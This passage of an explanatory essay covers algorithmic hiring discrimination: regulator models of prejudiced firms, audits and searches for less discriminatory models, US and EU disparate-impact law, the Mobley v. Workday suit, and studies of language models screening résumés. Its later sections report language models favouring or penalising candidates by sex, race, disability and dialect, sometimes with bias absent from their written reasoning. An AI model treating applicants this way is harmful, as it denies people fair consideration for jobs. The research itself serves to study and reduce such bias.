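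John Rawls suggested that people should choose principles as if they didn't know their own place in society. With no bonus, someone with a skill of 70 who doesn't know whether they belong to A or B has a 50 percent chance of selection if they are in A and 12 percent if they are in B, an average of 31 percent. With a bonus of 3.4, the average falls to 30 percent, but the worse of the two chances rises to 23 percent. Most people would probably accept that small drop in the average to protect themselves against the worse outcome, but how large a bonus they wanted would depend on how much they disliked risk.

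People who would set the bonus at zero and people who would set it at seven have the same reason to want accurate predictions and a better test for B, and to reject adding noise to A's scores. A committee could settle those points first and then debate the size of the bonus.

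## What if the builder does not share the values?

The committee that set a bonus for group B could apply it because it ran the organisation. Legislators, regulators and courts usually have less control because a firm builds the predictor and sets the cutoff. The firm wants profit, not a larger share of places for B, and some of its managers may also dislike B. An outsider who cares about B can restrict what the firm uses, make it disclose what it did, or hold it liable for the results.

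Rambachan and colleagues study this problem in the second half of their paper, where firms do the hiring. Some firms are prejudiced in Becker's sense, meaning they value output from a member of B less than the same output from a member of A. The regulator can't tell which firms are prejudiced, and its only tool is to specify which inputs firms may use.

### More inputs, more cover for prejudice

Suppose 1,000 people, half from group A and half from group B, apply to a firm for 400 jobs. Those who pass a test will produce 60 units of output on average and those who fail will produce 40, whichever group they belong to. The firm knows each applicant's test result and whether they live in the north or the south. Region doesn't help predict output once the test result is known, but 20 percent of northerners and 80 percent of southerners belong to B. Suppose also that the firm is prejudiced and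 counts output from members of B at 40 percent of its value, but can't see which group anyone belongs to.

| Applicants | Number | Members of B | Expected output | Worth to the prejudiced firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, passed | 300 | 60 | 60 | 52.8 |
| North, failed | 200 | 40 | 40 | 35.2 |
| South, passed | 100 | 80 | 60 | 31.2 |
| South, failed | 400 | 320 | 40 | 20.8 |

An unprejudiced firm hires the 400 people who passed, including 140 from B. The prejudiced firm hires the northerners who passed and fills the other 100 jobs with northerners who failed. It hires only 80 people from B, and its average output is 55 instead of 60.

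If the regulator bans the use of addresses, the prejudiced firm can use only the test results. Members of B make up 35 percent of those who passed and 60 percent of those who failed, so the firm's prejudice gives it another reason to prefer people who passed. It hires the same 400 people as the unprejudiced firm.

But the regulator doesn't know that addresses are useless. In another trade, people with long commutes might quit sooner, and banning addresses would make every honest firm worse at hiring. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility tradeoff. Each extra input can improve predictions, but it can also help prejudiced firms screen people out. They prove that if firms may not use group membership, a prejudiced firm will want to use every other input that carries information about it. One set of rules has to cover the whole market, so some discrimination always goes undetected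 if prejudice is strong enough to change how firms rank applicants.

### What full disclosure achieves

Now suppose that firms use algorithms and must disclose their data, their training procedure and their decision rule. The regulator can check that addresses don't improve the prediction once the test result is known. It can then ban group membership and every input that doesn't predict output, and allow the rest. In the model, prejudiced firms then make the same choices as unprejudiced ones, and discrimination falls to zero.

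Disclosing only the decision rule achieves nothing. The regulator would see that the firm favours northerners, but could not tell whether it does so because addresses predict output or because they predict group membership.

"Discrimination" here means only the share of prejudiced firms that choose differently from an unprejudiced firm with the same information and the same number of places. In the example, that share is zero after the audit, but 52 percent of A and only 28 percent of B get jobs. The regulator in this model wants only to remove the effects of prejudice. A regulator that also wanted to give B a bonus would need another tool, such as a subsidy.

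The result also depends on the assumption that group membership adds no information once the firm knows the other inputs. That is why banning the firm from using group membership does no harm here, although the planner in the first half of the paper wanted to use it. The assumption fails when a test is noisier for one group, and a firm that can't use group membership will then misread the scores.

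Another assumption is that members of B are more common among people with weaker qualifications. If 90 percent of those who passed belonged to B and 10 percent of those who failed did, the prejudiced firm would prefer people who failed, even if it didn't know their addresses.

Finally, the model assumes that the firms and the regulator agree on the outcome, that the audit reveals the true relationship between inputs and outcome, and that firms comply in good faith. An auditor who accepted cost as the outcome would have passed the health-care tool. The model is a good argument for letting regulators see training data, but it gives little reason to expect disclosure alone to close gaps between groups.

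### When the auditor sees only part

Firms rarely disclose this much. In a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Other firms now have a reason to run such tests through their lawyers.

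*Unpacking the Black Box*, by Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, studies a regulator that can learn only a limited amount about a complex model. It shows that requiring models simple enough to understand completely is wasteful if complex models predict much better and the firm's interests don't differ too much from the regulator's. A regulator that allows complex models should ask about the specific point on which those interests differ, such as racial disparities. A summary of the model's average behavior can miss these disparities, because the inputs that matter most overall may not be the ones that cause them. Unlike the regulator Rambachan and colleagues describe, this one can do well without seeing everything, if it gets answers to a few of the right questions.

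The timing of an audit also affects what an auditor can find. Before launch, the auditor can run the model on past cases, but the people who later apply may be different. After launch, the auditor can see who applied and who was selected, but faces the selective labels problem: outcomes are observed only for the people who were selected.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A regulator can also ask whether the firm could have reached the same accuracy with a smaller disparity. Two runs of the same training procedure can produce models that make equally many mistakes, but about different people. In theory, only one prediction is best for each combination of inputs, but builders have limited data, and training involves chance, such as which records the model learns from and in what order.

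The rule based on interviewers' ratings made 49 mistakes in 200 cases and selected 80 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. With more inputs, the firm might find another model that also made 49 mistakes but selected 76 men and 44 women. The gap in selection rates would fall from 50 to 32 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. Lawyers and computer scientists call such a model a less discriminatory algorithm.

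*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for when a firm can stop searching. It responds to critics who object that the search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. The firm states the cost of training another model, $c$, and the value of reducing the disparity by one unit, $b$. It keeps training as long as the expected reduction from one more model is greater than $c/b$, and counts only models that are accurate enough for its business.

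The firm doesn't know the expected reduction, but it can put a limit on it. If all the models come from the same random procedure, the chance that the 60th is the best of the 60 is one in 60. If no model's disparity exceeds 12 points, the expected improvement from the 60th is at most $12/60=0.2$ points. This calculation works only if the firm decides in advance how many models to train, because a firm that checks each result could choose a convenient moment to stop. Hays and colleagues derive a limit that holds with high probability whenever the firm stops and allows for the error in measuring each model's disparity on a limited sample. The firm can show this limit to a court as evidence that it has searched enough.

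The method was tested on public credit and housing data, using several standard types of model. In every case, the gain from one more model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than 10. For these data, the fear of an endless search seems exaggerated.

The guarantee covers only retraining with the same procedure. A firm might reduce the disparity much further with better inputs or a different outcome, and Hays and colleagues suggest trying these once retraining stops helping. The firm also chooses $b$. If training a model costs $100, a firm that values a one-point reduction at $10,000 stops when the expected gain falls below 0.01 points, while a firm that values it at $100 stops when the expected gain falls below one point. An outsider who cares more about the disparity than the firm does therefore has to set $b$, or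 at least challenge the firm's figure.

### Accuracy as a defence in US law

The main US law on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

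Accuracy can justify a disparity only if it is accuracy about the job. Federal guidelines from 1978 expect employers to validate a selection procedure that has an adverse impact, for instance with data showing that it predicts important parts of job performance. A model that accurately predicts which applicants managers will like hasn't met that standard.

The law is much stricter about separate cutoffs. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If A and B were races, an employer could not require a score of 70 from one and 90 from the other, although that rule is the most accurate. It also could not lower B's cutoff to equalise selection rates.

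The federal government now wants to narrow disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The order doesn't change Title VII.

The Justice Department went further in an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). The opinion is addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It treats disparate impact only as a way to detect practices likely to involve intentional discrimination. Under its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational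 way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumed job-related.

This would remove most of the law's power to limit statistical discrimination. A group-blind predictor built by people who dislike nobody can produce large disparities, but those disparities are poor evidence of intent. The 1978 guidelines call for employers to provide evidence that their predictions are accurate, whereas under the new standard a practice need only be plausibly related to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel bases its reading on recent Supreme Court decisions that limit liability for unequal results. That reading is harder to reconcile with *Griggs*, which did not require proof of intent.

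The opinion also creates a problem for anyone searching for a less discriminatory algorithm. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. A firm that trains 60 equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap is arguably also acting to alter racial balance. Yet under the third step of the test, an employer is still liable if it refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact, and the Office of Legal Counsel does not explain how a firm can avoid liability under both rules. A defender of the search could reply that the firefighters had already taken their exam, whereas no applicant has a claim to the first model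 a firm happens to train.

Federal agencies have since withdrawn several of their own rules. The Justice Department had already removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

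Employers still face lawsuits. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ's opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private and state-law claims. The courts will decide whether to adopt the DOJ's reading.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an "appropriate and necessary" way to achieve it. Other directives apply the same test to traits including sex, age, disability and religion.

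Accurate prediction can serve a legitimate aim such as hiring capable staff. But the firm must also show that the practice is necessary, which is hard if a less harmful practice would work about as well. This test is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's, which would accept a rational purpose.

Accuracy generally doesn't excuse direct discrimination by race or sex. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers set prices by sex when reliable statistics supported the difference. An insurer in the EU can no longer charge Frank more than Maya because men drive more dangerously.

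The directives allow "positive action" to make up for disadvantages, but the Court has kept it narrow. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented, as long as the employer considered each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that put sufficiently qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex ahead of better-qualified ones. A lower cutoff in predicted skill for group B would work much like the Swedish rule.

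| | Can accuracy justify a disparity? | Can cutoffs differ by group? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII under the three-step test | Yes, if it is accuracy about the job and no equally effective alternative has less impact | No |
| Title VII as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | Yes, and a plausible link to the job is enough | No |
| US law on age discrimination | Yes, if the employer relied on a reasonable factor other than age | Only in favour of older workers |
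| EU law on race and sex | Yes, if the practice is appropriate and necessary | Generally no, though a preference may break a tie |

A planner who used group-specific cutoffs to express welfare weights would therefore usually break the law in both places. The remaining legal options are mostly to use better data, predict a better outcome, and choose among models that treat everyone's inputs the same way.

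### Mobley v. Workday

The Workday lawsuit may show how US courts apply these rules to hiring software. Derek Mobley alleges that the company's tools have a disparate impact by race, age and disability. Workday didn't employ him or consider him for a job at Workday, so he argues that it's liable as an "agent" of the employers who use its software. As Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains, the court allowed the claims to proceed in July 2024. In May 2025, it provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective claim.

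HR Dive reported that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law and a disability claim proceed but dismissed a race-based disparate-impact claim. The age claim matters most for now, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age discrimination law from its opinion.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says employers choose whether to switch on the disputed features, one of which compares résumés with job postings. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined.

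Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect. Most job applications fail at any employer, so a tool could greatly reduce older applicants' chances and still leave most of them with the same results at both kinds of employer. Comparing selection rates by age would be more informative, but Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over don't include applicants' ages.

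The court has not yet ruled on whether the software is accurate or whether accuracy would excuse a disparity. It will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

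## What happens when values are trained into language models?

A committee that gives group B a bonus has to choose its size. Employers increasingly use language models to screen résumés, and the developers of these models try to instil values in them without choosing any such number.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing as accurately as possible. Any pattern that improves its predictions can shape its output, including patterns in who tends to hold which jobs. Developers then train this base model further on example conversations and on people's judgements about which answers are better. They use this second stage, often called alignment training, to teach the model to follow instructions and norms, such as not discriminating.

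### The same models before and after

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) measured what this second stage does to hiring decisions. The study tested 20 aligned models and 9 base models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. It generated 100 candidates for each occupation, using official data about the job for their education, experience and skills. Each candidate's résumé came in eight versions, one stating each combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Every model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

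The qualifications varied independently of the groups, so a regression could separate their effects. It describes the odds that a model chooses candidate $i$ over candidate $j$:

$$\log\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}=\beta_1\,\Delta\text{female}+\beta_2\,\Delta\text{Black}+\beta_3\,\Delta\text{disabled}+\delta\cdot\Delta X$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two candidates, and $X$ contains their qualifications and the order in which the model saw them. For the aligned models $\beta_1$ was 0.119, so a model choosing between a woman and an otherwise identical man picked the woman 53 percent of the time, 13 percent more often than the man. With candidates who were otherwise identical, the models chose Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than those without a disability. All 20 aligned models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates,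 but not all of them penalised disability. An employer that deliberately gave women or Black candidates such an advantage would generally break US law.

To isolate the effect of alignment training, Wang and colleagues compared each of ten aligned models with its base version. The first two columns of the table show how much each characteristic changed the odds of selection. The last two show each effect divided by the weight the models gave to a year of work experience.

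| | Odds, base | Odds, aligned | Worth in experience, base | Worth in experience, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +3% | +13% | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Black rather than white | +2% | +10% | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Disabled rather than not | −3% | −8% | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |
| One more year of experience | +10% | +49% | 12 months | 12 months |

On the regression's scale, alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent, and the penalty for disability by 152 percent. But it also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235 to 352 percent. The base models had chosen almost at random, so no candidate attribute had much effect on their choices.

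Measured in months of experience, alignment training barely altered the advantages for women and Black candidates and reduced the disability penalty. A disabled candidate competing with an otherwise identical rival did worse under the aligned models than under the base models. With four more months of experience than the rival, the same candidate had about even odds under the base models and slightly better than even odds under the aligned ones. So "amplifies" is accurate for otherwise identical candidates, but it doesn't mean that the aligned models gave more weight to group membership relative to merit.

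In the field experiments on human employers that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, Black applicants got 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants got 41 percent fewer, and women got 4 percent more. Compared with these employers, the aligned models reversed the racial gap, shrank the disability gap and widened the gap in favour of women. The comparison is rough, because the employers were deciding whether to reply to an application, while the models had to choose between two applicants. Estimates for human employers also vary a lot. A large experiment with major US employers found a racial gap of only about 9 percent.

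### Two mechanisms from the economics of discrimination

The models weighted general skills more heavily when the candidate belonged to a disadvantaged group. Raising general skills by one standard deviation added 0.19 to the log odds of selection for a white man without a disability. The increase was larger by 0.13 if the candidate was a woman, 0.12 if Black and 0.14 if disabled. Phelps's employer similarly gives more weight to a group's scores when it believes that skill varies more in that group. Human evaluators also sometimes infer greater ability from the same credentials when the person comes from a disadvantaged group.

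The other mechanism appeared when information was missing. The résumés described general skills only under past jobs, so candidates without work experience had no general skills listed. Alignment training introduced an extra penalty for such candidates in all three groups, as if the models had inferred weaker skills for these groups. Women without experience still had about a 10 percent advantage over otherwise identical men. The penalty for disabled candidates was 7 percent with experience and 11 percent without it.

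These patterns look like statistical discrimination, but Wang and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether the models' inferences reflect accurate or mistaken beliefs about the groups. Their experiment can't settle this because the candidates are invented, so there is no job performance to check the inferences against. The models may also not be estimating productivity at all. For example, a model could have learned from its training examples to praise accomplished women and carried that habit over to hiring.

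### What the examples covered

To investigate why disabled candidates fared worse than the other two groups, Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose developer publishes all of it. They classified 110,295 safety examples from its alignment training. Disability came up in 4.6 percent of the examples, nearly as often as gender (5.8 percent) and race (5.1 percent). But examples containing arguments for the group's equal standing were 34 percent less common for disability than for gender, and 40 percent less common than for race.

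In the larger Olmo model, alignment training shifted the final stage of processing towards choosing women and Black candidates and slightly away from choosing disabled ones. This fits the idea that the model learned most about the groups most defended in its training examples. It isn't proof, since the base models already penalised disability and the researchers didn't retrain a model on a more balanced set of examples. The researchers also suggest that the norm for disability is harder to learn. Equal treatment is the core of the norm for race and sex, whereas disability law also requires employers to make accommodations.

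An earlier study of dialect, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, had similar results. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 older models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers, without mentioning race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 69 percent of speakers of African American English and 62 percent of speakers of standard American English.

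Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 produced much more favourable adjectives, with an average rating of 1.0 compared with 0.2 for GPT-3, on a scale from −2 to 2. The adjectives it linked to African American English stayed about as negative, at −1.0 compared with −1.1. Common datasets for this kind of training contained no examples that taught equal treatment of African American English and standard American English.

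More recent models show the same split. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 called people with distinctively Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 3 percentage points. When the texts differed in dialect instead, all 19 called the writer of African American English hireable less often, by about 30 points. An employer might defend some of that gap for a job that involves formal writing. But 16 models also rated these writers as less intelligent, which would be harder to defend because the content was the same. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias auditors check most often, the response to names.

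Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more directly in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a narrow purpose) to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings as its standard English equivalent. This narrowed the rating gaps between the dialects for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, as it had in training, but the improvement didn't hold consistently when the model saw both versions side by side.

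Together these studies are good evidence that training models to be fair hasn't produced equal treatment, and that what models learn depends heavily on the groups, cues and tasks in their training examples. The evidence is weaker on how much any particular set of examples contributes, because most developers keep their examples private.

### Other tasks and other cues

Results are fairly consistent across tasks when prompts state an applicant's group outright. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate applicants from 0 to 100 for a loan, a final job interview and a rented flat. The prompts varied age, race, sex, citizenship and education, and held finances or work record constant. Each model rated each of 32 profiles ten times per task, for a total of 17,280 ratings.

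White men without degrees had the lowest average rating in all three tasks and Black women with degrees had the highest, with a gap of 2.9 to 3.7 points. Being Black added 0.9 to 1.6 points, being a woman 0.4 to 0.7, and having a degree 1.2 to 2.1. White men without degrees came last or second to last in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and task. Exceptions included Claude Sonnet 5, which rated Black applicants lower than white ones for credit.

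The hiring ratings averaged 94.7, so these gaps might make no difference if an employer interviewed everyone who scored above 90, but they might if it took only the top few scorers. Chupilkin didn't compare models before and after alignment training, and leaves the cause of the gaps open.

Asking about pay reversed the result for women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent on average. Differences between ethnic groups depended on the model.

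The male and female versions differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. Keita and colleagues therefore swapped the wording on 300 of the résumés and tested four of the models again. Male-typed wording raised the estimate for every model in both roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. Where these had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

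Keita and colleagues point out that a salary estimate is a different output from an interview decision, but they didn't test whether this difference explains the conflict with other studies. A salary question may call for a forecast of what the market pays, and the market pays women less on average. A model that forecasts pay accurately would then reproduce the gap, much as an accurate sales forecast reproduces customers' prejudice. A question about whom to interview leaves the model more room to apply a norm.

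Small changes in the setting can also lead models to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling models not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when they added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percent in interview rates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias.

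Karvonen and Marks then located the patterns of internal activity that distinguish Black from white and male from female candidates, and set them to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 percent in every case. It also worked when the résumé listed a historically Black college, from which a model could infer race even if the name were deleted.

Studies that signal race by name have the least consistent results. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) also found that Black men fared worst in simulated résumé screening. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names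 on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the choice between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as the names did.

An average effect near zero can also hide unequal standards. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on synthetic profiles for a freelance marketplace and found that a female or Arabic name had almost no effect on average. But the model penalised men with Arabic names less for lacking experience and more for lacking a reputation on the platform. It also relied more on demographic traits when it ranked candidates than when it scored them one by one.

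### From experiments to real hiring

Real applicants rarely state their race or disability on a résumé. They reveal it through names, colleges, memberships and ways of writing, some of which may raise a model's assessment while others lower it. Most people write job applications in standard English, so prejudice against dialect may matter more where software assesses interview transcripts or social-media posts. Employers add their own instructions and cutoffs, and a recruiter may overrule the software.

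Some evidence comes from real applicants, though it doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment during actual recruitment, in which human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports on data from one vendor's screening tool, which was not a language model of the kind in these audits. The data showed no adverse impact when all jobs were pooled, but analyzing each position separately showed adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants in many positions.

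Averages over many occupations could hide similar differences in language models. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage the aligned models gave women grew with an occupation's wage, and that the disability penalty was larger in occupations where more disabled people work. To learn how this affects people's careers, researchers would need records of which applicants a model recommended, whom the employer then hired and how those people performed.

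The effects could also add up across employers. Wang and colleagues note that a minority of firms account for much of the racial discrimination by human employers, whereas the patterns they found appeared in models from every developer they tested. A disabled applicant whom one firm's software ranks too low may therefore be ranked too low at the next firm as well, even if the two firms bought their software from different companies.
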